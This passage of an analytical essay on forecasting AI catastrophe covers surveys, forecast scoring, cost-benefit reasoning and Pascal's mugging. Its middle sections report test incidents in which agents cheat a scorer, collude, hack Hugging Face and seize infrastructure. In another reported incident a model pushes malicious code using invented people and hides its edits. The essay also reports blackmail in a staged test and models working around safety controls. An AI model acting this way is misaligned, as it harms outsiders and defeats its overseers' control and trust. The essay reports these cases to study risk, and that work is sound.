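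The estimate is five times as high with rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Panellists said that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

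Combining the two columns into a single forecast requires the probability of rapid progress. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best described events, but that is a forecast of how a panel will vote, not the probability of the event. Experts would give the same answer if they were certain that progress would be ambiguous and split the panel 23 to 77. Readers, including titotal, raised this objection to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute changed the wording of its report. If 23% were the chance of rapid progress, and progress were otherwise slow, the risk by 2100 would be 23% × 10% + 77% × 2%, or 3.8%.

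The panel also forecast smaller disasters, which could test its accuracy sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 16% chance of one by then. Five years without such an event would therefore be only weak evidence against their forecasts, and a disaster that killed 50 people would provide little evidence about the chance of one that killed 800 million.

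Superforecasters expected less of AI than specialists did in 2022, but by 2026 the gap had mostly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Forecasters therefore respond to evidence about what AI can do, but it is harder to determine how much that evidence should change their estimates of catastrophe.

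Even within LEAP, experts' forecasts vary a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, about half of this variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

Other surveys produce much higher numbers because they count smaller disasters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations continued their current practices. The survey counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion of damage, as catastrophic. LEAP's threshold is about 800 times as many deaths, so its estimates of 0.08% and 1% for 2030 don't contradict MIT's.

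### AI researchers and language models

The survey of 1,321 AI researchers that Kauk cites asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That outcome is much closer to existential catastrophe than the one in LEAP's question, but the survey question set no deadline. The mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

Those two figures can come from the same answers because a few high estimates pull up the mean. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. Someone who thinks all five are equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that an insurer should use the average of possible fire rates. But the mean is more sensitive to careless answers. If the last person had said 30%, the mean would have fallen to 9.2% and the median would not have changed. Neither figure corrects for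 the possibility that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey.

In a November 2026 study, Kauk asked 241 language models the same question five times at every reasoning setting they offered. The median answer was 10.0%. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but more expensive models gave higher ones, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that more capable models' estimates might rest partly on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says the results don't show this. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

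These are not 241 separate opinions, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar authorities. Correlation between estimates greatly reduces how much information a large group adds. If n estimates are equally uncertain, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

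With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent models is about 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than 10. Nobody knows the true correlation, because measuring it would require knowing the true risk. The same formula applies to the 1,321 researchers if their views have common sources.

### Can scoring expose exaggerated risks?

A long record of forecasts might show who is right if surveys can't. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that scoring forecasts can't detect exaggerated estimates of small risks.

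Two common ways to score a forecast are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The logarithmic score is ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score penalizes some mistakes about rare events much more severely. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, but their Brier scores are almost the same.

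Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is better, but only on the 1 question in 100 where the true probability is under 1%. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and p for the true probability. On one of those rare-event questions, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is:

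p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over p from 0 to ε, this is about ε/4, or 0.0025. F and G differ on only 1% of the questions, so the average over all the questions is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck makes each forecaster's score vary by far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). N must be around 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, for this to be much smaller than an advantage of roughly ε². Under the Brier score the advantage is only about ε³, so N must be around 1/ε⁶, or 10¹². They conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration in practice.

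These numbers are so large because F and G forecast *different* events, so most of the difference in their scores might come from the events themselves. If F and G forecast the same events, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is at least 1%, and the luck on those events cancels out.

Then only the rare-event questions matter. F gains slightly on most of them, where the event doesn't occur, and loses more on the few where it does. The variance of the difference between the two scores on these questions is approximately the average of p × (ln(p/ε))², which is also about ε/4. Over all questions, the variance is about ε²/4.

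For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected lead must be about 1.645 times the standard deviation of that lead. If m is the average advantage per question and v is the variance of the difference, then:

N × m = 1.645 × √(N × v), so N = 2.7 × v/m²

If the questions cover every probability, N is 2.7 × (ε²/4)/(ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε², or about 108,000. If the questions all have probabilities below 1%, N is 2.7 × (ε/4)/(ε/4)² = 10.8/ε, or about 1,080. The same method works for the Brier score, where the average advantage on questions below 1% is ε²/3 and the variance is about ε³/3.

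| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same events, all probabilities | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The lower figures are approximate. A set of 1,080 such questions would include only about five events, so a bell curve doesn't describe the effect of chance very well, and the true requirement is somewhat higher, though still closer to a thousand than to a hundred million. The Brier score is no worse than the logarithmic score here, because its smaller advantage comes with much less noise.

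Larger exaggerations take fewer events to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. The same test would take about 100 events if the forecasts were 3%, and about 3,000 if they were 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring encourages high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens can never recover, so they think an uncertain forecaster should choose the higher end of the range. But as they acknowledge in a note, the score rewards reporting the average. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should say 0.505%. This looks high beside 0.01%, but the score hasn't distorted it, because it is that person's honest probability.

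### From rare accidents to extinction

A test with a thousand unlikely events would be difficult but possible to run. Forecasters could estimate the chance that particular banks will fail or particular regions will have a severe earthquake within a year. The events would have to be mostly independent, since one financial crisis could cause fifty banks to fail and ruin a careful forecaster's score.

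Researchers can also test ways of eliciting small probabilities with questions whose answers they already know. Karger suggests asking people in different ways how likely someone is to die from a lightning strike or a falling fridge, then comparing the results. He told Rodriguez and Harris that early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produce more accurate small probabilities than others.

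In the public survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed the question. When they later removed the rarest of the examples they had shown people, several people chose the lowest odds still on the list. These people may have meant only that the risk was very small, so 1 in 30 million is no more reliable than 2%. As of the 2024 interview, the researchers hadn't tried the same experiment on superforecasters or AI specialists, whose estimates might also change.

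Better questions could therefore reveal who exaggerates the likelihood of ordinary rare events, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought impossible. But their other objection still holds. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at forecasting elections has no clear connection to aliens. Similarly, a forecaster who had proved reliable about bank failures and earthquakes would have learned from many earlier ones, but would have no such experience of superintelligent AI.

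## What the behaviour of current AI systems adds

Nobody has experience of a superintelligent AI, but researchers can now study weaker systems that break rules to reach a goal. They had much less to study when Hadshar (2023) searched the literature and interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics, for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. Hadshar found strong evidence of "specification gaming", which means meeting the literal wording of a goal without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a program that earned points for hitting targets in a boat race drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished.

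Hadshar thought the conceptual case for expecting AI systems to seek power was fairly strong, partly because of the theorems, but knew of no convincing example of a real system doing so. Language models had produced statements that they would like more power, but these might only have imitated their training data. One possible explanation for the lack of examples was that the systems of 2023 were not capable or goal-directed enough. If so, examples should appear as systems improve.

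Some of the first possible examples of misalignment came from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional employee who planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until they got it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. That criticism applies less to two cases from July 2026, because nobody designed either test to make a model attack outsiders.

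### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by launching tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI says the agents had reduced safeguards.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart discovered a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and some ran their own programs on its servers.

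The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

Carlsmith defines power-seeking as active efforts to gain and keep power in ways that designers didn't intend, because of a problem with the system's objectives. The agents collected passwords, took control of some of OpenAI's shared infrastructure and used someone else's computing resources. This behaviour fits the definition, so the gap Hadshar described has at least partly closed.

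Some of the agents, however, risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. This looks very different from a machine trying to entrench itself. It is still compatible with instrumental convergence, since survival is only a means to an end and these agents had found a use for giving it up.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help with the cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents. Over 90% of those already active on the message board took part. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that one agent called the attack malicious and refused. Most of the 700 agents that joined were copies of a few models reading the same messages, so they do not amount to 700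 independent pieces of evidence.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the main attack began.

METR's investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote while reasoning. But OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not examine how much damage the agents did, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last two questions matter most for forecasting a catastrophe. Even this much outside scrutiny is uncommon. A pilot study of ten alignment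 papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found none that cited an independent check of its main claim.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI found similar behaviour later the same month. Its agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

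AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in 10 of which agents took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these 10 runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

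AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish its task. In some runs, faulty instructions led it to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. But it also broke the limits in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task within them.

In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) blamed the evaluators, describing AISI as having accidentally attacked other companies while running models with their safety filters off. He is right that AISI was careless, as the institute largely accepts. But we can also learn something about the models from the incident.

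The two cases don't show how often AI systems misbehave. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three in which it had broken into real systems, or 1 in 47,000. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 1 in 5 of AISI's runs, almost 10,000 times as often. The comparison is rough, because AISI also counted failed attempts and the models and tasks differed. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In most of those records, Claude probably had no occasion to attack anyone.

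### Knowing that something is wrong

These cases count against one of the more hopeful arguments about AI. People once worried that a machine would follow a badly worded goal literally because it lacked common sense. Thorstad, building on work by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, replies that language models understand moral reasons, so they are much less likely to exploit a careless instruction. His evidence includes the chatbot that refused to give everyone tumours.

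This argument infers what a model will do from what it understands. But METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already described models that cheated on tests even though they were aware that their users didn't want them to.

AISI's researchers examined the gap by recreating the Mythos 5 incident in simulations. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers also rewrote the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting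 real people*.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad arguments for this, but it never gave a bad argument that they were real. Poor reasoning alone should produce mistakes in both directions about equally often, so it doesn't fully explain the pattern, which AISI calls "motivated reasoning".

Mythos 5 was right that the targets in the replays were simulated, but it had reasoned in the same way in the original incident, when the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if a model has written that it is in a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models, though only in cybersecurity tests.

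Thorstad's conversations with a chatbot now look like weak evidence. They show what a model knows, but AISI's replays show that a model can answer a question correctly and still act against that answer during a long task. The replays do less to weaken his conclusion, because it concerns *extreme* misalignment, in which a system would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals. Deceiving one software maintainer is far less extreme. Similarly, many people who know that cheating is wrong find excuses to cheat, but hardly any of them would help to overthrow civilisation.

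The model's moral knowledge may have had some effect, since a system indifferent to harm would not need to argue that its victims weren't real. But this is only a guess, because AISI cautions that written reasoning alone can't establish what caused an action.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Making a model capable therefore does not inevitably produce such behaviour.

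The newer models that attacked less also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the models could attack much more often in ordinary use than in tests. Suppose a model recognises the test in 80% of test runs and never attacks in those runs. If it attacks in 5% of all test runs, it must attack in 25% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test, and this higher rate is the relevant one for ordinary use.

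Newer models are not always safer. In September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be better aligned than Mythos 5 but slightly less aligned than Claude Opus 5. It also found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had allowed.

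### What developers admit, and how fast they are moving

Developers' documents describe the danger without estimating its probability. The news site Claw Times quotes the safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. The documentation says that if abilities continue to advance at their current pace, present methods "may not be sufficient to prevent catastrophic misalignment behavior in more advanced systems".

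"May not" fits a 1% chance of failure as well as a 50% chance, so this sentence cannot be scored as a forecast. It is closer to a surveyor's note that the wiring might not cope with a bigger oven. Anthropic also limited the scope of its separate risk report on the same model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Three days after publishing it, the company clarified that some passages covered only failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, not all future alignment risks. A reassuring statement about one model is not an estimate of the risk from its successors.

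OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one people get.

How many more they get depends partly on the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors.

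Suppose a system able to overpower humanity would have been eight years away at the old pace, and researchers need a year to investigate each serious failure and fix its cause. They would have time to fix eight failures. If AI progress doubles in speed and their work does not, they would have time for four. AI might speed up safety research as well, but METR measured progress on tasks with clear criteria for success. Safety research often lacks such criteria because it is unclear whether a fix has removed a dangerous tendency or only hidden it. The LEAP panellists made a similar point about governments.

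Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees doubt that the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. The report gives no count, and colleagues can persuade one another, so it can't be used to estimate a probability. But these employees have seen models that outside forecasters haven't. Keeping such models inside the company would give limited protection, since the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI used only internally.

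### From small failures to large ones

Misbehaviour by current AI systems is stronger evidence of takeover risk if a takeover would stem from the same motives and differ only in scale. A cashier who takes coins from the till might later take banknotes for the same reason, but her theft is much weaker evidence that she would burn down the shop.

In July 2026, AI agents showed some of the behaviour that a takeover would require. They pursued a goal past the limits people had set, gathered access that would help, cooperated on a large scale and deceived a person who stood in the way. But their goals were narrow and short-lived. Activity against Hugging Face fell once many runs had ended and the attack had yielded little useful information about the scorer. Nothing in either case suggests that an agent wanted lasting control over anyone or could have gained it.

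Carlsmith's six premises help show how much these incidents should change a risk estimate. The incidents bear most directly on the third premise, that systems which seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones that are equally attractive to use. Raising its probability from Carlsmith's 40% to 60% would raise the total risk by 2070 from 5.1% to 7.7%. But incidents can also prompt people to improve their defences. If that lowered the probability of the fifth premise, that power-seeking grows until humanity loses control, from 40% to 27%, the total would return to about 5.2%. The incidents could therefore make misalignment look more likely while leaving the estimated risk of catastrophe almost unchanged.

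How surprising the incidents were also matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that future systems will be dangerously misaligned, and otherwise expects them to be controllable. The table shows what that person should conclude under different illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of incidents by now if future systems will be dangerous | Chance if they will be controllable | Probability of danger after incidents | Probability of danger after none |
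|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents mostly come from bad goals | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Harsh tests provoke most models | 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Dangerous models hide some of their failures | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Dangerous models hide most of their failures | 40% | 60% | 6.9% | 14% |

The second row seems closest to what happened. Developers and evaluators ran huge numbers of tests with safeguards off, and some of the tasks were impossible, so a few incidents were likely even if future systems will be controllable. On these figures, the incidents raise the probability of danger only from 10% to 14%. If there had been no incidents, it would have fallen to 2.7%, a proportionally larger change.

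Anyone who treats the incidents as evidence of danger must therefore accept that their absence would have been somewhat reassuring. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception, because a misaligned system might hide its aims. That is true only if dangerous systems pass more often than safe ones, as in the last row. In that case, failing the test would be evidence of safety, so passing and failing can't both be evidence of danger.

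The same consistency applies to the researchers Hadshar interviewed, several of whom said that experiments and incidents were only a small part of their reasons for concern. The examples from 2026 should hardly raise their estimates if the lack of examples in 2023 hardly lowered them. The new examples count more against the views of sceptics who cited that earlier lack as a reason for calm.

A clean record is more reassuring the harder people have looked for problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. This is evidence against the claim that such models sabotage research whenever they can. But a short test can miss a lot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of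 Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed that model for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards.

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. Aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and confirming that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without one. Engineers instead rely on knowing how the parts of an aircraft fail, and nobody yet has that kind of knowledge about AI. Three thousand independent test runs without an attack would show, with the same confidence, only that the model attacks in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs under those conditions. A model that carried out a million similar tasks a day could still attack someone almost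 a thousand times a day.

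## Whether a small probability justifies costly action

Nobody will have billions of hours of trouble-free experience with superintelligent AI before deciding whether to allow it, so governments have to act on rough probabilities or choose not to act. Someone who forecasts a catastrophe starts from how likely it is. An insurer starts from what a precaution would achieve and what it would cost, and economists have a simple rule for comparing the two. A measure is worth its cost when:

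(cut in probability) × (loss) > cost

The first term is the cut in the risk rather than the risk itself, which was Nordhaus's point about asteroids that nobody could deflect.

US government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. They base this on what people say they would pay for safety, or on how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The United States has about 335 million people, so the loss from a catastrophe that killed them all would be $3,350 trillion. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth a thousandth of that, or $3.35 trillion, which is about 12% of what the country produces in a year.

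Nobody could pay $3,350 trillion, so the method makes sense only for small changes in risk. It also can't price permanent disempowerment, because employers don't pay workers extra to accept a chance that humanity loses control of its future.

People who forecast a catastrophe and people who consider it a tail risk often support the same cheap measures and disagree about expensive ones. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should pay up to $3.35 trillion for it, and someone who puts it at 20% should pay up to $67 trillion. They would disagree only about measures that cost between those amounts. Yudkowsky and Soares are an exception. They doubt that modest precautions would prevent the catastrophe, so they could value those precautions less than someone with a more moderate estimate of the risk would.

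### Two estimates of what to spend

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the rule to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they put the chance of one at about 1.85% per decade, using estimates by Toby Ord. They list measures such as vaccine research, early detection of new diseases, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years.

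They assume that these measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at a cautious $7 million each. Even if the government pays at once and the benefit comes only after ten years, it is worth $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

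The calculation gives no weight to people in other countries, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so one can accept it without caring about the distant future. Its weak point is the assumption that the measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar and find it plausible, but they don't derive it from evidence. They can defend the pandemic measures separately, because COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. The AI measures have no such support, but they would cost at most $10 billion and, on the same figures, would pay for themselves if they lowered the risk by 1 in 65,000.

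The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that 4% was the ideal amount.

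In the main case of his model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove only a quarter of it. The main case gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending is still 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of them. It is also zero in the main case if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

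Spending 15.8% fails the simple rule. Ten years of that spending would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones appears to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. If all ten years of costs are counted, the first dollar spent in his main case returns about 40 cents in benefits, and the best amount to spend is zero.

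But this is largely because Jones assumes that even the first few billion dollars would achieve very little. Per dollar, Shulman and Thornley's measures reduce the risk about 20 times as much as spending does in Jones's main case, though the comparison is loose because their measures also cover pandemics and nuclear war. Still, the case for spending depends at least as much on the effectiveness of safety measures as on the size of the risk, and people debate effectiveness far less.

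### The mugger's offer

Expected-value reasoning has a problem when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill people if he is refused. The number of people he threatens to kill has far more digits than the universe has atoms. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but multiplying even an absurdly small probability by that many deaths gives an expected loss much greater than five dollars.

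Yudkowsky worried that as a threat gets bigger, its probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset the greater harm. A standard way to judge unfamiliar claims is to treat them as less likely the longer their shortest description is. Adding one character to that description might make the stranger's story a hundred times less likely, but it can multiply the number of victims by vastly more than a hundred. Yudkowsky would refuse to pay, but he feared that an AI built to follow such a calculation would have no reason to refuse.

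In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) gives a version with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

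Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can dominate a decision even without a mugger. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub persuades Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving humanity. He then points out that every choice has some such chance. Driving to one supermarket might cause a crash with a diplomat on the way to sign a peace treaty, while the calming blue packaging there might prevent some future leader from starting a war. A person who took these stories seriously would have to choose a supermarket by comparing invented probabilities, and ordinary evidence, such as food prices, would hardly matter.

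### What each way out costs

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why every solution to the problem has unwelcome consequences. Suppose you are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only a thousandth, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of living any longer is less than 1 in 10²¹.

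To avoid this, you must refuse one of the swaps, even though it offers ten times as much for almost no extra risk. If you refuse none, you must either accept the final ticket or hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Few people find that view attractive, because it resembles the preferences of the man who paid to go from tea to juice to coffee and back to tea.

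One way to justify refusing costly action is to ignore very small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring those below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and Condorcet proposed a limit of 1 in 144,768. But someone who used Buffon's limit would ignore each of 200 independent risks of 1 in 20,000, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1%. Whether a risk falls below the limit also depends on how people describe it. The probability of extinction by asteroid on one particular day is below any sensible limit, while the probability of extinction from any cause this century may be well above such a limit.

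A more careful version ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability. This avoids the problem with descriptions but gives strange results near the limit, where a chance just above it of creating one good life would be at least as good as a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ such lives. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen adds that people who reason this way can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

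Another answer is that value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. The mugger then gains little by promising more. Beckstead and Thomas test this idea with a coin toss. On heads, one option gives 10 billion happy years and the other gives 10⁸⁰. On tails, both give an hour of misery, but the second adds one more second. If 10 billion years is already close to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and the first option is better. A ceiling on the value of the whole world also implies, oddly, that if life had gone wonderfully in distant galaxies, the world might already be so near the ceiling that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty here would add almost nothing.

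The remaining answer is to follow expected value wherever it leads. Someone who does this will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a better one, if the better one is large enough. They should also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. Taleb's treatment of ruin as infinitely bad has the same difficulty. Unlimited value also leads to strange choices when every prize is finite. Suppose a lottery offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. Someone following expected value would therefore swap whatever they won for another ticket, even though that ticket can only win a prize from the same list.

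Government cost-benefit analysis avoids the mugger in a cruder way, by limiting the losses it counts. At Pascal's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, a chance to save every American is worth about 34 cents, and a mugger can't raise that figure by promising more. The drawback is that the calculation leaves out everyone who isn't an American alive today.

### Whether AI risk is a mugging

A 1% or 10% risk is very different from a risk of 1 in 10 quadrillion. For the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer asked people in AI safety how likely extinction is within a decade, and got answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%. None of them gave a tiny probability and then argued that it matters because the future is so large. People who reject these estimates should argue that they are too high, rather than call them a Pascal's mugging.

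Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, objects that the relevant number is the chance that your action makes a difference, not the size of the risk. Suppose God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the toss.

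One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be very small. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) compares a gift to AI safety with one to a malaria charity. According to the paper's online *Summary*, giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction this century by 1 in 10 billion. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 0.8 lives on average, while the same gift to the malaria charity saves 2.5. The AI gift does better only if future people count. But Kosonen cautiously assumed an extinction risk of 0.1%. If the risk were 5%, and the gift removed the same share of it, the AI gift would save an average of 40 people alive today.

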